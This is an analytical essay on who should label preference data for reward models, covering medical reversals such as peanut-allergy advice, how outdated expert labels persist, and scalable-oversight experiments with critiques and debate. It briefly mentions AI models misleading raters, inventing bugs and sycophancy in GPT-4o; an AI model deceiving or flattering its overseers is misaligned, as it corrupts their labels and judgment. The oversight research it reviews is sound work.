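For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and the other 79 were inconclusive.

Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) took this to mean that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. That doesn't follow, because researchers don't choose which practices to test at random. Suppose doctors have 1,000 established practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers are good at spotting doubtful practices, they might test 50 of the 100 that don't work but only 75 of the 900 that do. They would then reverse 40% of the practices they tested (50 out of 125),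 although only 10% of all the practices don't work.

Later reviews were broader. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 among 1,542 trials in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The share of reversals depends heavily on whether the total includes trials of new treatments, which can't reverse an established practice.

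| Review | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies of an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | 64 | 4% | 13% |

*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined guidelines instead of trials. In a sample of 129, it found 11 cases in which a medical society advised against something it had earlier recommended, without recommending a replacement.

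None of these figures is the error rate of medicine. They depend on which practices researchers chose to test and which trials editors chose to publish. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established even if only some doctors used it, and systematic reviews, which combine the available studies, confirmed just over half of their 396 reversals. But the counts leave out useless practices that nobody has tested. A developer therefore can't use these reviews to estimate how many of its medical labels rest on a false belief, though the reviews do show that such beliefs occur in every branch of medicine.

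### The advice to keep peanuts from infants

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to delay eggs until age two, and peanuts, nuts and fish until age three. British guidelines from 1998 also recommended keeping allergenic foods from such infants. The theory was that eating these foods early could sensitise a developing immune system. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* (Leo, Dean and Chan, 2012) notes that the AAP presented no evidence for the delay. In 2008 the AAP replaced its advice with a statement that no convincing evidence supported waiting beyond four to six months.

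Meanwhile, researchers in London had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British infants typically ate no peanuts in their first year, while Israeli infants usually started at about seven months. This suggested that avoiding peanuts might be causing the allergy.

Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in a trial called LEAP, reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. The trial enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The researchers gave each infant a skin test, excluded those who reacted strongly to peanut, and randomly assigned the rest to eat peanut products every week or to avoid peanuts until age five.

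Among infants with no reaction to the skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. Among infants with a mild reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* estimates that feeding peanuts to about seven such infants prevents one case of the allergy. The old advice was meant to prevent the allergy, but it had probably caused it in some children.

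### What a label from 2005 would have taught

Suppose a laboratory had been training a chatbot on preference labels in 2005. A parent asks whether a seven-month-old with severe eczema can have peanut butter. Answer A says to wait until the child is three. Answer B says to have the child tested for peanut allergy first and, if the result allows it, to start feeding small amounts of smooth peanut butter regularly.

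A paediatrician who followed the AAP's guidance would have picked A. A second and third would probably have agreed, so the label would have looked very reliable. More years in practice would not have helped, because when a child who has avoided peanuts becomes allergic anyway, the doctor can't see what would have happened if the child had eaten them.

If 95 of every 100 labels favour A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of about 2.9 points over B. The language model then learns to give answers like A. The reward model may also learn a broader rule, for example that a good answer recommends delaying any food that often causes allergies, which would affect answers about eggs and fish too.

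Ten years later LEAP shows that B was right, but the labels stay the same unless someone changes them. The formula has no term for a label's date or rater. A newer language model's early training might include text about LEAP, so that it gives answer B unprompted. If the developer still uses the old reward model, B will get the lower score, and reinforcement learning will push the language model back towards A.

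Adding new labels helps only slowly. Suppose the developer has 1,000 old labels on this question, 95% of them for A, and starts collecting new ones. The table shows how strongly the old and new labels together favour A.

| Labels in the training data | Share favouring A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old | 95% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 old, plus 200 new (95% for B) | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 old, plus 1,000 new (70% for B) | 63% | 0.5 |
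| 1,000 old, plus 1,000 new (95% for B) | 50% | 0 |
| 200 new only (95% for B) | 5% | −2.9 |

If the old labels stay in the data, the developer needs as many new labels as old ones just to bring the two answers level. If it removes the old labels, 200 new ones are enough to make B the clear favourite. But it can only remove them if it knows which labels depended on the old advice, and a choice between two answers doesn't record that.

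### Experts who haven't caught up

In the third row of the table, only 70% of the new labels favour B. This is realistic because not all doctors change their minds when the evidence changes. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that doctors abandon ineffective practices "slowly and with resistance".

Leo and colleagues surveyed paediatricians and dietitians in British Columbia in 2010, two years after the American Academy of Pediatrics dropped its advice to delay giving infants allergenic foods. Paediatricians were more likely than dietitians to recommend delaying peanuts and eggs, and most dietitians recommended no delay. The comparison is a little rough because paediatricians could tick several foods on a paper form, while dietitians could pick only one answer online. Still, a laboratory that hired paediatricians, the better-paid profession, to label questions about peanuts might have got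 more outdated labels than one that hired dietitians.

The pattern continued after LEAP. In 2017, American guidelines began to recommend introducing peanuts early. A national survey a year and a half later, reported in *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*, found that most paediatricians knew about the guidelines but only 28.9% followed them fully or with a few deviations. This figure exaggerates the problem for labelling because some obstacles were practical, such as a lack of time to supervise a feeding in the clinic. A better measure is the 40.6% who gave answers compatible with the guidelines for all three imaginary infants in the survey, each with a different level of risk.

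Age may matter too. In *Clinically Relevant Topics and New Tendencies in Childhood Nutrition*, a survey of Spanish paediatricians, those aged 56 to 70 agreed more than younger ones with delaying allergenic foods for children with a history of allergy. A developer that weighted labels by years of experience could favour the older advice.

### Do language models hold on to outdated medicine?

Research on outdated medical knowledge has mostly tested language models' own answers. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned 16,501 medical reviews into questions that a model could answer with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The reviews came from Cochrane, an organisation that collects the evidence on medical questions and often updates its conclusions. For 512 of the questions, a later review reached a different verdict from an earlier one.

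The researchers put the questions to eight models released between 2023 and early 2025, without giving them the reviews. On the 512 changed questions, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. These percentages are weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, because a model guessing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the newer verdicts better than the older ones.

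A minority of the changes were reversals like the one about peanuts. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. If a model still answers "not enough information" to such a question, its answer is out of date, but it doesn't recommend something that turned out to be harmful.

Other results from the study are more convincing. The models did worse on questions from every year after 2016 than on older ones, and they often cited reviews more than ten years old. OLMo 2's training text is public, so the researchers could search it for the reviews' titles. Older reviews appeared more often, presumably because writers had had more time to mention them.

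Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made the task easier and tested newer models in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. They checked whether each model's answer reflected the change at all, and whether it included every important part of the change.

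GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%. Models more often left out a condition, applied the new advice to the wrong patients or got its strength wrong than repeated the old advice, which Qwen3-4B did in only 5.9% of its answers. In the peanut case, a model might correctly recommend early feeding but leave out that an infant with severe eczema should be tested first, which could be dangerous.

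GPT-5 graded most of the answers, but two clinicians checked 300 of them. They judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share that were complete.

A model might also fail to tell strong evidence from weak. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) had 22 downloadable models grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a claim, was right 47% of the time. But a classifier that used only the words of the claim did better on the study's main measure,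 so the activations may just reflect differences in vocabulary between well-supported and poorly supported claims.

As examples of claims that once seemed well supported but turned out to be false, the study used 395 of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues had collected. Every true claim with the top evidence grade came from one other source, which had its own writing style. The study therefore can't show whether a model recognises a reversed practice or only its source's writing style. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

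### How to test a reward model directly

All three studies test language models' knowledge or writing, not which answers a reward model scores higher. Frick and colleagues did test reward models against known answers, but not on questions whose answers had changed. It is clear how old expert labels could keep a model's answers out of date, but none of these studies measures how often that happens.

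The guideline changes that Zeng and colleagues collected would make a good test. For each one, researchers could write two answers of similar length and style, one following the old guideline and one following the new, and see which a reward model scores higher. If the model often scored the old answer higher, the cause could be its labels or the text it was trained on before them.

To separate these causes, the researchers could train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs of answers. Doctors would label the pairs using only the old guidelines for the first model and only the new ones for the second. The researchers would then compare the models on related questions that the labels didn't cover. If the first model preferred outdated advice on those questions too, it would have learned more from the labels than which answers to prefer on particular questions.

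### Is this a problem with experts?

Lay raters would probably have been no more accurate than experts about peanuts. In a survey described in *Peanut Allergy in Children*, only 31% of new and expectant caregivers of infants at risk of peanut allergy were willing to introduce peanuts before or around six months, and 40% would do so only after 11 months. Parents get much of their advice from doctors and older relatives, so they may adopt a medical belief later than doctors do and keep it longer.

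However, lay raters may agree less about the doctrine. Suppose that in 2005 only 60% of parents had chosen the answer that delayed peanuts. Answer A would then have led by 0.4 points instead of 2.9, and the developer could have reversed that lead with far fewer new labels. So when experts are wrong, their agreement makes the mistake harder to undo. This isn't a good reason to prefer lay raters in general, since their labels would be less certain on the many questions that doctors get right.

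Raters from other countries could have helped more. An Israeli parent in 2005 might have picked answer B because everyone she knew gave their babies peanut snacks. She would have been right, even though she couldn't have cited a trial. A laboratory that noticed Israeli and British raters disagreeing would have had the same clue that led to LEAP.

A model's early training text is also outdated, as the search of OLMo 2's text suggests, so a model might recommend delaying peanuts even if no expert had ever labelled an answer. Up-to-date expert labels could help correct this. But a large body of text contains both the old advice and the reports that overturned it, often with dates, so a model can learn that the advice changed, whereas a preference label only rewards one answer over another.

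### Dating the labels and citing the evidence

The simplest precaution is to record each label's date and the guideline or belief it relied on. When the AAP changed its advice in 2008, a developer with such records could have found every label that depended on the old advice and stopped using it. Relabelling 1,000 pairs would cost about $42,000 at the expert rates used earlier. The developer would then have to retrain the reward model and the language model.

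The accuracy of new labels depends on what the raters know, so the developer should give them the new guideline instead of assuming they have read it. The developer also shouldn't reverse labels after every surprising trial. Herrera-Perez and colleagues first identified 415 possible reversals, then dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted them. For another 109, the reviews were inconclusive. While the evidence is unsettled, it may be safer to withdraw the old labels and wait before adding new ones.

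Unlike dated labels, rubrics can show how weak the evidence for a belief is before anyone disproves it. Suppose the laboratory in 2005 had asked its paediatricians to write a rubric and cite a study for every point. A paediatrician who gave a point for delaying peanuts until age three would have looked for a trial and found none. She could then have known that nobody had shown the delay to work, even though she couldn't have known that early feeding was better. The best answer at the time would have been that official advice was to wait, but that the evidence for it was thin. Neither A nor B included this, so the paediatrician couldn't express it by choosing between them.

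Requiring strong evidence for every point in a rubric would be impractical. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence, and 48% rest on the lowest. Cardiologists still have to treat patients, and a rubric that left out everything uncertain would barely cover most of their questions. It could instead include the grade of evidence beside each point and deduct fewer marks when an answer departs from weakly supported advice, if the answer explains why. People should probably assign those grades, because the models in Tayebi Arasteh's study did it badly.

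## Can AI assistance replace expertise in a rater?

Professional raters are expensive and can share a mistaken belief, so a laboratory might prefer to give lay raters an AI assistant. Maria, the parent who doesn't know the usual doses, needs only a reliable note that answer B gets the dose wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of help since 2022, and it often makes lay raters more accurate. But in some of the newer trials, the raters would have done as well or better by copying the assistant's answer.

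### The sandwiching design

The standard test is called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The test needs a model that is more capable than a typical person at some task but less capable than an expert. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from experts, who only check the results at the end.

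If non-experts with AI assistance do as well as experts, the assistance has made up for their missing training. The long-term aim is to find methods that would still work if models knew more than any expert and nobody could do the final check.

A test for preference labels would have parents label pairs of answers about fever with an AI assistant's help, and have paediatricians label the same pairs. One drawback is that the test would count any disagreement with the paediatricians as a failure, so Paul, who picks B for its clear steps, would fail however good the assistant was.

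*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a version that avoids this. A non-expert asks a model for something they can't fully specify or check, such as a piece of software. An expert who takes no part in producing it then uses their knowledge to judge how closely the result matches what the non-expert wanted.

### Search, critiques and debate

An assistant could help Maria by searching for a dosing chart and showing her the relevant line, with or without an explanation and a verdict. It could also write a critique of each answer, pointing out, for example, that B's dose is above the maximum for a child of that weight.

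In a debate, one copy of a model argues for answer A and another for answer B. Each can attack the other's claims, and Maria decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, which would give an advantage to the copy arguing for the truth.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Bowman and colleagues tested people with and without a chatbot's help on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Participants answered 57% correctly on their own and 75% when they could talk to the chatbot. The chatbot alone scored 57%, or 66% with the best prompting method. A published estimate for a panel of experts was 90%.

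The study had no expert participants, and its conditions favoured AI assistance. The results cover only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who had scored 84% without help and so already had the knowledge the model was meant to supply. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This simple strategy could explain the gain. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

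The numbers fit this explanation well. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, a score of 57% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had copied the model on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. This assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. If these assumptions are roughly right, the gain didn't require anyone to notice a mistake by the model, and it would shrink as models learned what laypeople already know.

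*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested assistance meant to expose mistakes. OpenAI's labellers looked for flaws in summaries of long texts, and some labellers were given eight critiques written by a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check that labellers weren't just accepting bad criticism, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that were valid was nearly the same with or without help.

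This is good evidence that critiques can close a knowledge gap, although the gap existed mostly because labellers hadn't read a long text closely. Anyone with enough time could have found the flaws, whereas spotting a wrong drug dose takes medical knowledge. Saunders and colleagues first had labellers compare answers, as they do for preference labels, but found that task harder to work with. A labeller who finds more flaws in both answers may still not know which is better.

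Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also invented some. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, although most of that data wasn't code.

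Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate, mainly with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were more accurate when two debaters argued for opposite answers than when a single "consultant" argued for one.

These experiments may overstate how useful debate would be for labelling, for two reasons. First, the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only 50% of the time. A judge who always believed a real assistant would do much better, because real assistants are usually right. Second, the debaters could quote the story to support their claims. A parent who hears two models disagree about a drug interaction may have no such passage to look at.

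### Lay raters who trust the assistant too much

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with a more realistic assistant, which was right about three-quarters of the time. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, so the results are better evidence of how people use help than of what current models can do. The questions each had two possible answers and covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules.

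In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then discussed them with the model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a short debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall gain was not significantly larger than the other participants'.

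The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of web research per question. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. All of them saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The list may not have helped because too few of its suggestions were good. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful.

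More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a parent might confirm that a drug is suitable for children and then also trust the dose GPT-4 gave.

Another ten people answered the same questions with web research but no AI. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered anyone's score, but the two high scores show that some non-experts can research such questions very well.

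### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowdworkers and an AI checker that could search the web each judged whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with labels from high-quality human raters, so the ground truth was also a human judgment.

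On all 1,918 sentences, individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time and the checker 87.7%. The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and on 280 sentences at most 62% of its verdicts agreed. On those 280, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

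The researchers then gave different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the checker's output for the hard sentences. Without help, individuals were right 71.3% of the time when the checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results with selected quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but when the checker was wrong, people did significantly worse than unaided raters. A one-turn debate made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because people ignored it.

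Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3% when crowdworkers were shown evidence for the hard sentences. Jain and colleagues credit the assistance, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the assisted round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, practised crowdworkers without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

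The table compares the trials that measured lay raters with and without help.

| Experiment | Lay raters alone | Lay raters with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 75% | 57% to 66% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with the model | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, with web research | 73% | 73% to 74% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues, sentences the AI was unsure about | 69% | 73% | 60.5% |

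Lay raters with AI help did better than the AI alone only when they already had knowledge it lacked, or when the researchers had chosen questions on which it was weak. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a review of 106 earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI.

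None of the trials in the table had experts answer the same questions with and without the assistant. Adding those two groups would show whether experts are worth their fee. If assisted experts did no better than assisted laypeople, a laboratory could hire laypeople instead. If neither did better than the AI alone, it could use the AI without paying either group, at least for questions with a right answer.

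### Errors and priorities that come with the help

A good assistant can close Maria's knowledge gap, but a bad one can make her labels worse. Suppose it wrongly tells her that A has the incorrect dose and B the correct one, and she believes it. B now seems better to her on both correctness and clarity. Her total is 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, so her chance of picking A falls from 38% without help to 5%.

Other parents would read the same note and make the same mistake. If all the raters were like Maria, about 95% would choose the wrong dose, and the reward model would learn to score B three points higher. The labels would look very reliable, as they did with the paediatricians who shared a textbook.

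Lay raters may also struggle to tell when the assistant is unreliable. Tseng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched experts' labels 84.5% of the time on one legal dataset and 44.5% on another. Newer models may do better on both, but someone without legal training could easily trust the model with the second task because it did well on the first.

Correct facts won't give a lay rater a professional's priorities, so Paul would still usually pick B. If the laboratory wants to know what parents prefer, that is the right result. If it wants labels that reflect a paediatrician's priorities, it has to put those priorities in the raters' instructions and should disclose that it did.

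An assistant can also unintentionally change raters' priorities. Most of the critiques written by Saunders and colleagues' model were about omissions from the summaries. Labellers who read the critiques gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from labellers who had no help. They may have learned about serious omissions, or the repeated criticism may have led them to care more about completeness. In the second case, a reward model trained on such labels would favour longer answers partly because the assistant did.

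A cautious laboratory would have the rater choose first, then show her quotations from reliable sources without a verdict and let her choose again. It would keep both labels and have a comparison group choose twice without the quotations. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment came to a similar method on their own. They found it useful to ask the model for individual facts before asking for help with the whole question, and one said this kept false answers from influencing them.

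### When the model writes better answers than the expert

Experts face a different problem when a model's answers are better than their own. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* describes a Stanford study, reported in June 2026, in which 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students of contract law might ask. They then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

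A professor whose answer lost to the AI's may still be a good judge, since someone who wrote a reply quickly may still recognise a better one. But the study can't show how well the professors judge, because it used their preferences to measure quality. They may have preferred the AI's answers for their legal content, clarity or length. The harm flags suggest that style wasn't the only reason, though a flag is also one professor's opinion of another's answer. Sarath Sanga, a co-author at Yale, points out that legal questions often have no single right answer.

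The AI did about as well as the best professor. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that professor would also beat a typical colleague about 75% of the time, so the professors probably differed from one another about as much as a typical professor differed from the AI. The study doesn't show that the best writers are also the best judges, so a laboratory that hired only the best writers might not get better labels.

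### How well experts find a model's mistakes

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested experts' judgment more directly, using long answers from several fields, some correct and some flawed. Experts judged whether each answer, or each sentence of it, was correct, and in most of the tests they also had to explain what was wrong. The right-hand column shows how often an AI grader found that their explanation matched the error other experts had identified.

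| Material | Judge | Correct verdict | Identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | One clinician | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Python programs | Programmers | 98.4% | not tested |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about law | One attorney | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The programmers' score fits the earlier point about checking. They had to provide test cases, so they could run the code instead of relying on their impression of it. In Lojban, the experts did much better than all five models tested, the newest of which was from early 2025. On the hard medical questions, almost all the models did better than a single clinician.

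In the medical study, clinicians judging GPT-4's answers recognised only 44% of the flawed ones. That is alarming, but the researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have been right 72% of the time, but only because so many were flawed. Most of the clinicians also worked in Britain, while the questions came from an American exam.

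However, the researchers left out 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had picked the official answer. This removed some faulty questions, but probably also some on which both clinicians were wrong, so the 57.7% may be too high.

The clinicians' trust in GPT-4 may have been part of the difficulty. Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that GPT-4 did badly on this set. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians, who shared the questions among them, did not change in this way. The questions before and after the warning also differed, so this is only weak evidence that doctors, like laypeople, can defer to a model.

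### What would show that an expert can still judge?

The law professors could take a fairly simple test. Another lawyer would put one legal error into each of a set of good AI answers without changing their length or style. The professors would compare each original with its altered version, say which is better and name the error. They would have to name the error because they could otherwise pick the right answer for the wrong reason. Lay readers and an LLM judge would do the same task.

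For science, researchers could use existing material from *FindTheFlaws*, for which specialists prepared a correct and a flawed solution to each of 191 questions from the GPQA exam, with errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. Researchers could show both solutions to other scientists and ask them to choose between them, as a rater does when giving a preference label.

An expert who does worse than the AI on this test could still be worth hiring. In Jain and colleagues' study, crowdworkers were less accurate than the checker overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. We should therefore judge an expert by whether combining her labels with the AI's is more accurate than using the AI's alone.

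Experts should check a random sample of the labels the AI is sure about, as well as the cases where it is unsure. The published percentages work out to about 236 mistakes by the checker, roughly 125 of them on sentences above the confidence threshold. A laboratory that sent people only the uncertain cases would have missed more than half of the errors.

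## Whose preferences should a reward model follow?

Suppose a laboratory has found a paediatrician with excellent judgment about doses. She prefers the terse answer with the right dose, while Paul, who can read the dose off the bottle, prefers the one with clear steps. Neither is mistaken, so better measurement won't settle their disagreement. The laboratory has to decide whose preference should count, and on which questions.

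### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer might want raters to play. They might extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to look at. They might give evidence, either about a fact, such as the right dose, or about what a community thinks, such as which words it finds offensive. Or they might hold authority, so that their choice settles the matter because of who they are. Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature" that represents the wider public.

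How a developer should use raters' votes depends on the raters' role. Suppose ten raters compare the two fever answers and seven choose B. If their job is to extend the developer's judgment and the developer prefers A, the developer can overrule all seven. If they are giving evidence about the dose, their votes should count only as far as they know about doses, and one pharmacist could outweigh them. If they are giving evidence about what parents like, the split is the result, so the developer should record that 70% prefer B. If they have the authority to decide by majority rule, the developer should train the model to favor B even if the developer disagrees.

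The table follows Coyne's scheme but adds that, where a ground truth exists, it is a better check on factual labels than the agreement among raters that Coyne accepts. Experts who learned from the same textbook can agree on a mistake.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check them | How to count votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own labels | Majority, and the developer can overrule it |
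| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Compare them with a ground truth, or failing that with one another | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't penalise disagreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't penalise disagreement | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

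Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because its researchers tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic came closer to the evidence role in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them for agreement.

Many project teams mix the roles without noticing. OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whether to judge this by the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little.

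A more serious problem arises when a company misdescribes the experts' role. It might say that doctors decided how its model answers medical questions, when in fact it hired only doctors who agreed with it and overruled them if they later disagreed. The doctors would then seem responsible for any harm, even though the company had kept control.

### The case for experts

Most people who ask about a dose want the right one and can't check it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. Linda Zagzebski later applied this idea to belief. She argued that people with good grounds to think someone else is more likely to reach the truth should adopt that person's belief and set their own reasons aside, because mixing in their weaker judgment would only add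 errors.

Maria wants the right dose, and she is more likely to get it if the reward model follows the paediatrician's labels rather than her own.

But the argument works only if the expert is more accurate than the user and is trying to answer the user's question. Scientists meet the first condition on the GPQA exam, but political scientists forecasting the fall of governments apparently don't. A paediatrician who thinks Paul ought to care less about clarity isn't trying to answer the user's question, and neither is a doctor who recommends a hospital visit out of fear of blame.

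The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people who set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority is badly wrong. An Israeli parent who deferred to American paediatricians about peanuts in 2005 would have ignored good evidence from her own neighbours. Deferring through a reward model makes this problem worse, because a user who sees only the final answer can't tell which experts' labels trained the model or how old those labels are.

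### The case for users

Users live with the result and know what they are trying to do. For example, the survivors of partner violence surveyed by Prakash and colleagues knew better than the researchers which safety advice was practical.

Overriding users also raises a moral objection to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her agreement. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force her. He allowed one kind of exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

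Maria is like the man at the bridge. She picks B without knowing that its dose is wrong, so a model that gives her A is giving her what she wants. Paul picks B even though he knows about the dose. A developer that gives him A because it thinks he ought to value correctness more is being paternalistic, but only mildly, since he can still ask for clearer steps. Their labels are identical, so a developer that overrides lay raters in general helps Maria but is paternalistic towards Paul.

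However, the case for deferring to users is weaker for preference labels than for ordinary choices, because a label also affects the answers other people get. A user's right to take his own risks doesn't entitle him to choose risks for them. When Paul picks B, he makes the model more likely to give B to Maria, who can't correct the dose.

### The case for a representative body

Some questions have no correct answer and affect too many people for each user to decide alone. One is how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to prevent one missed illness. A parent can weigh the consequences for her own family, but a needless visit lengthens the wait for everyone else in the emergency room.

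Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group can have an authority that no single rater has, as long as the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. People who lose one vote still have a reason to accept the result if they have a fair chance of winning others. In Collective Constitutional AI, an existing method, a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them to individual answers.

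It is hard to say which public such a group should represent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, and that a single default can't suit all of them. It isn't obvious why a sample of Americans should decide for Indian parents. In a worldwide sample, people from a small country might lose every vote, and they would then lose their reason for accepting the results.

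A vote can't settle facts either. Coyne would ask the public whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, even though that question has a factual answer, because the choice between answering and refusing affects democratic life. A panel could reasonably decide whether the model discusses the result, but its decision wouldn't change who won. On questions that depend partly on facts, such as the one about hospital visits, panel members would first need information from experts.

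### Dividing the questions

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate kinds of question. People who know the subject would judge whether a dose is right, and a sample of the community would judge what is offensive. The developer could decide whether the model sounds excited or neutral, since the model represents the company and nobody else has a strong claim to choose.

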